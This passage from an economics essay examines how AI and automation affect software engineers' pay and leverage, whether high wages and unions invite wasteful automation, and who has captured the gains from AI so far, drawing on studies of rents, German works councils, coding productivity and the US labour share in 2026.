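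The same essay argues that companies pay the premium for whatever skill currently limits their progress, and only while they have the cash. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, so even a nine-figure package is a small expense. If that spending fell, or if AI took over the work that now limits progress, researchers' pay could drop quickly without any change in their ability. Something similar but milder happened to software engineers after 2022.

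### Who still has leverage

There are perhaps a few thousand star researchers among millions of tech workers, so their pay isn't representative. But it depends on two conditions that apply to anyone who bargains alone. The employer must stand to lose a lot if the person leaves, and other employers must want the same skills.

Some ordinary engineers still meet both conditions. Serval, an AI start-up, was offering $30,000 signing bonuses in November 2026 to fill 100 engineering posts, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). One start-up is thin evidence, but the Chinese market shows a similar pattern. Demand there has spread from researchers to developers who understand a particular business and can build AI into its work. 虎嗅网 reports that this has made experienced staff over 35, who used to be the first candidates for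 layoffs, more attractive to employers.

Engineers who know one company's systems very well are hard to replace, but that knowledge is worth little elsewhere, so their employer may doubt that they would leave. They have the most leverage when their departure would do immediate damage, such as just before a product launch.

Junior developers are in the weakest position because they don't know any system well and hiring has fallen most at their level, leaving them with fewer alternatives. Experienced generalists used to find other jobs easily because almost any software company could use them. They now need another company to be hiring when they ask for a raise. Those who also depend on a visa or have a large unvested grant need that company to offer unusually generous terms.

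## Do high pay and unions invite automation?

An employer saves more by replacing an expensive worker than a cheap one, so high pay may encourage automation, whether an engineer negotiated it alone or a union won it for a whole group. A more precise version of this worry is that firms replace people with machines that cost the economy more than the people did.

### How rents lead to wasteful automation

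Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add rents to the task model from their earlier work. Workers with the same education and background share a base wage, which is what they earn in jobs that pay no rent. Other jobs pay more by some mark-up:

wage = base wage × mark-up

A job with a base wage of $60,000 and a mark-up of 1.5 pays $90,000. Mark-ups can come from union contracts, licensing rules, bargaining or custom. Some firms also choose to pay above the going rate so that staff work hard and stay, which economists call an efficiency wage. Extra pay for unpleasant work or specialised skills does not count as a rent.

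A firm gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper, and it counts the worker's full wage, including any mark-up over what they could earn elsewhere. For the economy, the benefit of freeing the worker is what they produce in their next job, which the model values at their pay there. Replacement is therefore wasteful when the machine costs less than the worker's current wage but more than they would earn elsewhere.

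Suppose an insurer pays a claims assessor $100,000 a year, similar people earn $70,000 on average in other jobs, and software that does the same work costs $85,000 a year. If the insurer buys the software, it saves $15,000, and the assessor moves to a $70,000 job and loses $30,000. The economy is $15,000 worse off because it has spent $85,000 on software to free a worker who produces $70,000 elsewhere. If the software cost $60,000, the insurer would save $40,000 and the assessor would still lose $30,000, so the economy would gain $10,000.

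A pay cut would prevent the waste. At $80,000, the assessor would cost less than the software and earn more than in another job. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume fixed mark-ups and acknowledge that the waste disappears if firms and workers bargain efficiently over both pay and jobs. But pay is often hard to cut. A union contract or licensing rule may prevent a cut, and a firm that pays well to keep staff diligent would lose that benefit by paying less.

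Firms also have the most reason to automate the jobs with the highest rents. Suppose software could do the work of assessors at two insurers, one paying $100,000 and the other $75,000. If its annual price per assessor fell between those salaries, only the first insurer would buy it. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation falls more heavily on high-rent jobs even when new machines are equally suited to high-rent and low-rent ones. They call the result rent dissipation, because the displaced workers move to jobs that pay smaller rents or none.

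### What happened in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on the US labour market from 1980 to 2016, comparing 500 groups of workers defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. To estimate how much work each group lost to automation, they calculated how much of the fall in each industry's labour share was associated with its use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and divided that loss among the groups according to who did the industry's routine jobs. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay range lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

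Average wages in groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks fell by about 20 per cent relative to others. To find out how much of this was lost rent, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared wage changes across each group's pay range. The lowest-paid members presumably earned no rents, so their pay should have fallen only because demand for the group's work fell. Wages between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group's pay range fell by about 16 per cent for each 10 points of tasks lost, while those between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30 per cent. They treat the difference as rent that workers lost along with the better jobs.

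They checked this by following workers' movements between jobs. Automation pushed the exposed groups out of industries and occupations that paid more than others for similar people, out of jobs whose holders lost the most pay when laid off, and out of jobs that people rarely quit. Low quit rates are relevant because people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere unless it is unpleasant. Depending on the method, the lost jobs paid an estimated 19 to 45 per cent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35 per cent.

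Leaving aside competition between groups for each other's work, the model gives a simple rule for a group's average wage:

change in wage ≈ 2 × growth in output − 2 × share of tasks lost − 0.35 × share of tasks lost

The factor of 2 comes from an assumption about how hard it is to replace one task with another. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised US output by 14.4 per cent, partly through heavy investment in equipment. That gain in output adds about 29 per cent to everyone's wage. A group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks would still end up about 5 per cent ahead, while one that lost 20 per cent would end up about 18 per cent behind. In practice, displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs and hold down pay there, which spreads about two thirds of the harm from lower demand. The workers who held the better jobs bear the loss of rents in full.

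With competition included, automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between the groups since 1980. Lower demand for the exposed groups' work accounts for 42 points of this, and lost rents for the other 10. Lost rents matter more for explaining why some workers' real wages fell. Real wages of men without a college degree fell by 6.5 per cent over the period. The model predicts a fall of 2.4 per cent without lost rents and 8 per cent with them.

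Automation made production cheaper, which raised total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by 3 per cent over the 36 years. But it also pushed workers out of jobs where their work was worth more, which cancelled 2.7 points, or 90 per cent, of that gain. If rents in the lost jobs were 20 per cent instead of 35, the loss would be 60 per cent of the gain. On the central estimate, automation raised average real wages by 0.5 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent if no rents had been lost.

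The 60 to 90 per cent range is less certain than the evidence that workers lost good jobs. It assumes that automation cut the cost of a task by 30 per cent, a figure taken from industrial robots and applied to every kind of technology. If the true saving were twice as large, the same loss of rents would cancel a little under half of the gain. Many of the same workers also lost rents in those years because US unions declined. But union decline probably does not explain the whole pattern, because the study of job moves held each job's pay premium fixed and so measured only movement between jobs.

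### Would the result apply to software engineers?

Most of the losses in the US study fell on people without degrees. College-educated workers lost rents at a similar rate per automated task but lost fewer tasks. This is some reason to expect the same effect among professionals once machines can do their work. But the study assumed that firms automated only routine tasks, and much of what AI now does in software is not routine in that sense.

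The result would apply to engineers only if their pay contains rents rather than rewards for scarce skill. Before 2022, engineers often got raises by changing employers, which suggests that their rents were small. Since then, their outside offers have worsened while base pay has hardly changed. If an engineer earns $180,000 and the most she could earn elsewhere falls from $180,000 to $130,000, her mark-up rises from 1 to 1.38 without a raise. That is close to the estimated mark-up for the jobs lost between 1980 and 2016. A slump in hiring can therefore create the conditions for wasteful automation even where workers have no union.

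For high pay to invite automation, it would also have to be hard to cut. Shares and bonuses make up a large part of many engineers' pay, and employers can reduce them more easily than salaries. A company that can award smaller share grants has less need to replace engineers to save money.

The cost of AI matters most. If a system could do all of the $180,000 engineer's work for $20,000 a year, the company would replace the engineer at any salary they were likely to accept. The engineer would lose a great deal, but the economy would gain. If the system cost $250,000 a year, including the cost of checking and correcting its output, the company would keep the engineer. The rent changes the company's decision only when the system costs between $130,000 and $180,000, so the risk of wasteful automation is greatest when AI is only slightly cheaper than a person.

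For this kind of direct waste to occur, AI must also take over tasks completely. Acemoglu and Restrepo find none when technology makes people more productive at tasks they continue to do. A coding assistant that speeds up an engineer's own work falls into that category, unless it lets the company give the work to someone else.

### The objection to unions

A successful union raises pay above what its members could earn elsewhere, which makes more machines worth buying. If a union won the claims assessor a 15 per cent raise, to $115,000, the insurer would consider software costing $110,000 that it would have rejected before. On this argument, unions raise their members' pay for a few years but lead employers to replace them sooner.

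There is evidence that expensive labour encourages automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industries with higher rents automated more, and they cite work by Hémous and colleagues in which labour market reforms that raised wages led to more automation. They add that high pay and later automation can be correlated for other reasons. For example, well-run firms might both pay more and adopt new technology earlier.

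How much sooner a raise gets workers replaced depends on how quickly machines get cheaper. In the table, the software's price falls by 30 per cent a year, and the insurer replaces the assessor as soon as the software costs less than the salary. The last two columns show the total the assessor earns above the $70,000 outside option before being replaced.

| Software price today | Time until replacement at $100,000 | Time until replacement at $115,000 | Total rent at $100,000 | Total rent at $115,000 |
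|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 6 months | 1 month | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| $150,000 | 14 months | 9 months | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| $300,000 | 37 months | 32 months | $92,000 | $121,000 |

The raise always brings replacement forward by about five months, the time the software's price takes to fall from $115,000 to $100,000. If the price fell by only 5 per cent a year, the raise would bring replacement forward by almost three years, but the assessor would also have much longer to collect the higher salary. The raise pays off if the software is still far too expensive to compete, but leaves the assessor worse off if it is nearly competitive. A union that waits until employers are already testing replacements has therefore probably missed the best time to ask for more money.

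The example assumes that the union bargains only over pay. The printers and dockers also bargained over jobs and pensions, so replacing them cost their employers more than the price of the machines. If the insurer in the original example had to make up two thirds of the assessor's $30,000 loss, it would owe $20,000 a year to save $15,000, so it would keep the assessor. If the software cost $60,000, the insurer would still replace the assessor, and both sides could gain. Bargaining over the terms of replacement can therefore discourage wasteful automation without stopping useful automation.

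Removing unions would not stop employers from automating too much. Employers sometimes choose, for their own reasons, to pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Employers with power over wages also have an incentive to over-automate, because they may have to raise everybody's pay to attract one more worker, so hiring costs them more than the new worker's wage.

### What happened to jobs

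Germany is a good place to test the objection, because it has more robots per worker than the United States or most of Europe, and its unions are stronger in some regions than in others. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues studied 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, and used robot purchases in seven other European countries to filter out changes specific to Germany.

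Robots did not reduce total employment. Each additional robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but a similar number of new jobs appeared in services. Where exposure to robots was higher, people already working in manufacturing were more likely to stay at their original plant, mostly by moving into a different and usually better-paid occupation there. Those who had to leave typically lost earnings. The loss of manufacturing jobs fell most heavily on young people entering the labour market, many of whom started in services instead.

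Dauth and colleagues then divided the areas by union membership in 1993, before most of the robots arrived. This timing matters because robots may also weaken unions. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) found that they did so in the United States between 2004 and 2014. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers as a percentage of the area's manufacturing jobs in 1994.

| Manufacturing jobs held by | Areas with more union members | Areas with fewer union members |
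|---|---|---|
| Incumbents still at their original plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Incumbents at another manufacturing plant | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Everyone else | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs in the more unionised areas, and existing workers there were twice as likely to keep their place because of robots. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unions invited automation. But neither total is statistically distinguishable from zero under a more cautious method, and the areas may differ in other ways that affected the results.

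Stronger evidence comes from comparisons of individual workers. In German plants with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council, which can object to dismissals and has a say over transfers and working hours. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) matched production workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers at plants that had no robots, separately for plants with and without a council. The sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

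Where there was a council, workers at plants that adopted robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than workers at plants without robots. Where there was no council, robots did not improve retention, and after three years workers were about 1 point less likely to have a job anywhere. For workers aged 55 and over, the fall was about 3 points, and councils raised their chances of still having a job by around 2 points.

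Works councils improved retention only where there were many job seekers for each vacancy. Where workers were scarce, employers kept them anyway. This matters for technology workers because a hiring slump weakens an individual's threat to quit just when a formal say over dismissals becomes most useful. Unlike unions, works councils cannot call strikes or negotiate basic pay, so the study is better evidence about job protection than about the effect of union wages.

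Protecting existing workers can mean less hiring of new ones. Plants with councils hired significantly fewer people than plants without them around the time they adopted robots, although total employment changed no differently in the two groups. Huetsch (2024), a study of US local labour markets since 1980, finds that unions shifted the burden of automation from older to younger workers. Layoffs were expensive, so firms reduced hiring instead, often before installing the machines. *Unions and Automation Risk*, which follows individual workplaces over time, finds that automation can lead to more hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this increase.

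International comparisons give a similar picture. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) covers 28 rich democracies from 1998 to 2019. As exposure to robots rose, industrial employment of young and less-educated people fell more in countries with strong unions, while workers over 35 and those with degrees did better. Unemployment among less-educated adults stayed low and steady where unions were strong. Where unions were weak, it fell as robots spread, but from a higher starting point. Countries differ in many ways besides their unions, so this evidence is weaker than the studies of individual plants.

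In Germany, by contrast, entrants lost fewer manufacturing jobs in the more unionised areas. But those estimates are imprecise, and most of the other evidence suggests that organised workers shift part of the burden to people not yet hired. A union of software engineers that protected only its members' jobs could therefore worsen the shortage of junior posts.

Some employers respond to unions by cutting jobs directly. Wang and Young (2022) studied workplace union elections in the United States between 1981 and 2005 and found that unionisation reduced a workplace's employment and its chances of survival, especially in manufacturing and other blue-collar industries. They suggest that some employers could avoid dealing with a new union and others opposed it. Neither explanation depends on automation, so the job losses do not show that unions hasten it. Workers can lose jobs after organising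 even if no technology is ready to replace them.

### What happened to pay

The threat of automation can hold pay down even if the employer never automates. In Leduc and Liu's model, this threat is strongest in a boom. Firms that struggle to hire would normally have to raise pay, but automating a vacant job also becomes more attractive when hiring is hard, so workers win smaller raises than they otherwise would.

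Employment responds differently from pay. A firm has more reason to create vacancies if it can automate those that attract no suitable applicant. In Leduc and Liu's data, when computing equipment became cheaper, the exposed industries with larger falls in wages also had larger rises in vacancies and larger falls in unemployment. They estimate that without the threat of automation, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people would fluctuate 36 per cent less relative to wages. But their model lets firms automate only vacant jobs, so it doesn't cover the replacement of current employees.

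Union membership does not seem to protect workers' pay from the threat of automation. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined US survey data on pay with an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. The possibility of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology, and it lowered them more in labour markets with more union members. It also reduced the extra pay for experience in an occupation. Older engineers could likewise keep their jobs but lose part of this premium if their knowledge becomes easier to replace.

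German evidence suggests that unions do help. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers. This may be consistent with Arnoud, because unionised pay could fall further when automation becomes possible and still end up closer to the value of the work than non-union pay. But the two studies measure different things in different countries, so this is only one possible explanation.

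Findeisen and colleagues found that works councils had no effect on average pay when plants adopted robots, but production workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 per cent more than they would have without a council. The gap arose because similar workers took pay cuts at plants without councils, while those with a council kept roughly the same pay. Councils cannot negotiate basic wages, but they can influence which pay grade an employer puts someone in, so they can resist a demotion when a robot takes over part of the job.

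### Which machines employers bought

Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with works councils were about as likely to adopt robots as similar plants without them, and used about as many per worker. This doesn't fit the idea that organised workers make automation more attractive, which would have led plants with councils to buy robots sooner or in greater numbers, or the idea that councils obstruct it, which would have led them to buy fewer.

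The share of robots that worked behind safety fences was 17 percentage points higher at plants with councils. These machines are usually larger and more productive than the cheap ones that work alongside people. After adoption, value added per worker was about 30 per cent higher at plants with councils than at comparable plants without them. Before adoption, the gap was about 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

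The paper's explanation fits the example of the claims assessor. If a council makes it harder to dismiss people, the firm has to take some of the workers' losses into account, so a robot that saves only a little is no longer worth buying. The plants that still automate have more to gain from it, and they have more reason to retrain the workers they keep. The share of staff who received training was about 5 percentage points higher at plants with councils before adoption, and 14.5 points higher during it.

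This evidence against the objection is encouraging but weaker than the evidence on retention. The comparison of equipment covers only 187 plants and is reported as a pattern rather than a causal effect. Councils may be more common at well-managed plants that would have bought better robots anyway. Adjusting for size, industry, age and the share of skilled staff reduces but does not remove that risk.

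The rights of a works council also differ from a union's power to raise pay. A union that won large raises but had no say over automation might lead its employer to automate more, as the objection predicts. A works council that influenced dismissals and training but not basic pay would give the employer less reason to automate.

### Unions and new ideas

Unions may also affect how much firms invent, because a company that expects a union to claim part of the profits from a successful project may invest less in research. Bradley, Kim and Tian tested this in *Do unions affect innovation?* by comparing US firms where a union narrowly won a workplace vote with firms where it narrowly lost. Firms on either side of a close vote are probably alike in most other respects, so later differences between them are likely to be due to the union.

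Three years after the vote, firms where the union had won produced 8.7 per cent fewer patents, and the quality of their patents was 12.5 per cent lower. They spent less on research, their inventors became less productive and some of the most innovative left. Firms also moved research away from states where unions had won elections. This is the strongest evidence for the employers' case, but it applies most directly to workplaces where the vote was close, and a union that wins by a large majority might have a different effect.

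Studies from other countries are less negative about unions' effect on innovation. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) finds that unionised Italian firms were more likely to file patents than non-union ones. Walsworth, in *What do unions do to innovations?*, followed a sample of Canadian employers over time and found that unions had no strong negative effect on their ability to create or improve products. The Italian result is only a correlation, and neither study has a comparison as clean as one based on close union elections. Labour relations also differ between countries. US unions usually organise one workplace at a time, which makes it easier for a firm to move its research elsewhere.

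The complaints that unions reduce patenting and that they speed up automation partly conflict. A union that discourages research could slow the development of machines that replace its members, although a firm that invents less can still buy machines from others. Inventors leaving is probably the more serious risk for technology companies, because their strongest engineers have the best outside offers. A contract that set only minimum pay rates would reduce that risk, but it would not stop a company from moving its research to a site without a union.

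## Who has received the gains so far?

AI has greatly increased the amount of code programmers write, but the increase in finished software has been much smaller. Employers and workers therefore have smaller gains to divide than the most widely quoted figures suggest.

### How large the gains are

Programmers adopted AI early, and most steps of their work leave a record. A developer saves small changes as "commits" and bundles them into a "pull request" for colleagues to review. The team later publishes a new version of the program, called a release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

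*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. It uses difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. It separates assistants, which suggest code as a person types, from agents, which carry out longer tasks with little supervision.

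| Measure | Assistants (Chen and Stratton) | Agents (Chen and Stratton) | All tools together (Demirer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% | 17 times as many |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% | +150% |
| Finished work | no clear rise | no clear rise | +30% |

Finished work means releases in the last column and completed tasks and projects in the other two. Of the assistants' effects, only the rise in commits is statistically significant. Chen and Stratton can rule out that agents raised the number of completed tasks by more than 12 per cent. They also checked whether tasks had become bigger, by predicting how long each would take an engineer, and found no change.

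Both studies put the shortfall down to the work that people still do after the code exists. At the firms that adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage, and arrive at an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Anything below 1 means that the two are complements. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is:

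output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^−⅓

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises by only 24 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. An extra hour of human effort, however, adds 2.4 times as much output as before. On this reasoning, the people who check and release software should have become much more valuable, at least until colleagues who used to write code move into reviewing.

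The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who chose to use the tools, largely on public projects. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely use the tools. Neither study covers systems released since the summer of 2026, and AI that could review code reliably would remove much of the bottleneck.

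### Customers

Competition should eventually pass some of the savings on to customers, but the evidence from consumer software is discouraging. Demirer and colleagues found that developers had been publishing more new apps since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not discovered them yet.

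These marketplaces leave out software that businesses buy or write for themselves, where customers might have gained more. Prices could also have fallen without any rise in use. But there is no sign yet that consumers have gained much in the form of software they want.

### Employers

American companies as a whole are making higher profits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that companies outside finance produced 5.0 per cent more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Their labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.8 per cent and their profit per unit rose by 18.7 per cent. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), total corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second.

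Tracing those profits to the use of AI is much harder. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms use AI, but few use it deeply, and most AI spending goes to subscriptions. Executives reported productivity gains that had not yet shown up in revenue, probably because revenue lags. They expected small net job losses in the near term. Large companies planned to cut routine clerical posts in particular, while small ones planned to add technical posts.

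Firms do not seem to have taken the gain by cutting their engineering teams either. Chen and Stratton find no significant effect of agents on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so they could have missed a sizeable cut in engineering jobs.

### AI companies and their staff

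AI suppliers receive part of any gain as fees. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who cost $200,000 each a year, and AI raises their output by 5 per cent, which is worth $1 million a year. If the tools cost $5,000 per engineer a year, the suppliers receive half the gain. A firm with a small gain therefore has little left to share with its staff.

The suppliers have large financial commitments of their own. Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives the clearest view of these. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Most of that money will go to cloud companies, chip makers and data centre owners.

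Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion does not show that investors were paying for everyone else's cheap AI. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes the company had issued that convert into shares, which accounting rules required it to revalue as the shares became more valuable. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

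Anthropic's employees have received by far the largest gains of any group of tech workers. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold stakes worth $232 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, puts the average above $40 million and reports that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Those 400 are about 8 per cent of the staff and hold at least 17 per cent of the total.

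The staff's share of the company is less certain. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The $232 billion is 13 per cent of the company at the closing price, or nearly 16 per cent at the offer price. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven hold about 240 million shares each, or about 9 per cent of the company between them. If the $232 billion includes their stakes, the rest of the staff own much less than 13 per cent. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

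These employees got their shares without a union, by joining a young company that wanted people with scarce skills and paid them partly in equity, which then rose enormously in value. But 5,300 people is fewer than one for every thousand Americans in computer and mathematical jobs, and most start-up shares never become valuable. A share price also reflects the profits that investors expect, so most of this wealth depends on gains that AI has yet to produce.

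### Staff at firms that use AI

Patents provide the best evidence on how an ordinary firm shares a windfall with its staff. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova, Williams and Zidar, 2019) linked US patent applications to tax records and compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose applications it initially rejected. A valuable patent makes a firm more profitable for reasons that have little to do with most of its workers, so any raise that follows is a share of the windfall.

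For each extra dollar of surplus per worker from a patent, average earnings rose by about 30 cents, and by roughly twice that for people who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application. The gains went mainly to men and to workers in the better-paid half of the firm, and both groups became less likely to leave. Firms hired more people, but starting pay did not change.

A likely reason is that experienced staff are expensive to replace, so the firm pays to keep them, while newcomers compete with everyone outside. This suggests that senior engineers would get a good part of any gain from AI and junior engineers very little, even if the firm hired them. The 30 cents is also three times the typical share in other studies, which is one tenth, so workers without a union can do fairly well.

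The patent evidence is an optimistic guide to AI for two reasons. A patent stops rivals from copying the product, which gives the firm a lasting gain to share, whereas rivals can buy the same AI tools. A patent also does not make existing staff easier to replace, as AI can.

The effect of AI on seniors and juniors could differ even if employers had no windfall to share. In the model in Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), *Immiserizing Automation*, production needs both senior and junior tasks, and only people who have worked as juniors can do senior ones. When software takes over junior tasks, the long-run wages are:

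junior wage = cost of the software

senior wage = α × ((1 − α) ÷ junior wage)^((1 − α) ÷ α)

Suppose α, which measures how much senior work matters in production, is 0.6. Before automation, the junior earns 40 and the senior 60 of every 100 a pair produces. If software can do the junior's work for 30, the junior wage falls to 30 and the senior wage rises to about 73, because cheaper junior work makes each senior more productive.

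When the software saves little, seniors gain about as much as juniors lose. A young person still loses overall, because the lower wage comes first and the higher one only years later. Fewer people then enter the career, and the economy's output can fall in the long run. Those who were already senior when the software arrived do best, because they never earned the lower junior wage. Asriyan and colleagues find some support for the model in the history of robots in US industry. Where robots mostly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of staff rose, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened.

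Their model assumes that firms compete freely for experienced workers. If few firms are hiring, senior engineers may become more productive without getting a raise. Experienced programmers do seem to gain more from the tools. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of 160,000 developers published in *Science*. The study found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

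It is hard to tell whether senior workers' pay has also risen. The payroll records that show the hiring gap leave out bonuses and shares, which are the most likely ways for a technology company to reward senior staff, and the Danish earnings records end before most firms had AI agents. People who were never hired can't benefit through higher pay, so they can gain only as customers or shareholders.

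### The labour share in 2026

The labour share is the widest measure of how workers are doing. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything earned from production in the country, including profits, rents, interest and some taxes. The annual figures below come from *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

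| Period | Employees' share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 | 58.4% |
| 1997 | 55.0% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2014 | 52.2% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2024 | 51.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

The year 2026 is on course to be the first since 1929 in which employees' share of income is less than half. A different measure of the labour share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates for businesses outside farming, was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

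Pay is still rising, but more slowly than productivity. Productivity grew by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation. The productivity figure is a revision of the first estimate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

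Some economists think the labour share is a poor guide to workers' welfare. Income that does not go to wages need not go to shareholders, as Long (2026) points out in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, a blog post for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent, while dividends and interest grew by 52 per cent. Rental income, which includes an estimate of what homeowners save by not paying rent, grew by 92 per cent, and taxes on production and imports grew by 87 per cent.

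This is a good reason not to treat the whole fall as a transfer to shareholders. But after-tax profits grew by 113 per cent over the same period, and profits kept for reinvestment grew by 168 per cent. Shareholders also own those retained profits, and benefit if reinvesting them raises the company's value. Homeowners' rental income does little for young graduates who rent.

The labour share may also overstate how well most workers are doing. The economist Jared Bernstein notes in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that it can rise because the highest earners are doing better while low earners fall behind. US accounts generally treat shares as wages when an employee receives them as pay, so large grants to a few thousand Anthropic employees could raise the labour share while everyone else's pay stood still.

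### Lost power or technology?

Economists have argued about the causes of the long decline since well before modern AI. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, attribute it mainly to workers' loss of bargaining power as unions shrank and employers became more responsive to shareholders. They estimate that workers' rents fell from about 12 per cent of value added in US companies outside finance in the early 1980s to about 6 per cent in the 2010s. Others argue that firms gained power over their customers and raised prices. Stansbury and Summers object that this would have led firms to produce less and hire fewer people, yet the unemployment rate the economy could sustain without rising inflation fell.

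Bivens and Zipperer also blame workers' loss of power, along with the long periods in which Congress let the minimum wage lose value and policymakers tolerated high unemployment. Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity was growing fast, but unemployment was low enough that employers had to compete for staff, and typical workers got healthy raises. The labour share rose from 55.0 per cent in 1997 to 56.6 per cent in 2000, which supports their argument and shows that rapid technological change does not always reduce it.

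They also argue that the answer depends heavily on the economist's model. If labour markets are competitive, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed in their earlier estimates, a fall in some workers' pay must come from lower demand for their work, which points to technology. If employers have power over wages, policy and institutions can matter just as much as technology.

Falling rents are also consistent with two explanations. Unions may have lost the power to defend well-paid jobs, or automation may have targeted those jobs (rent dissipation). Both probably happened, and each made the other easier, since machines weaken strikes and workers without a union have less say over which machines the employer buys.

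*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, lists technology, rising price mark-ups and the growth of "superstar" firms, which are very large, efficient companies that need few workers relative to their sales, as the main long-run explanations in academic research. The post calculates that essentially all of the fall in payroll's share between 2019 and 2024 came from changes in pay relative to output within each of 14 sectors, rather than from output moving towards sectors where pay takes a smaller share. The same was true in the two previous downturns.

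That result rules out the simple explanation that sectors with low wage shares, such as manufacturing, grew at the expense of the rest. It does not distinguish between weaker unions, new machines and the growth of superstar firms, since each would reduce pay within a sector. The timing helps a little more. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) links the recent decline to workers' bargaining position, which has worsened markedly since the pandemic, when employers were scrambling for staff. The weak hiring of recent years fits this account, though AI may have contributed to that weakness.

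### How much of the fall could be due to AI

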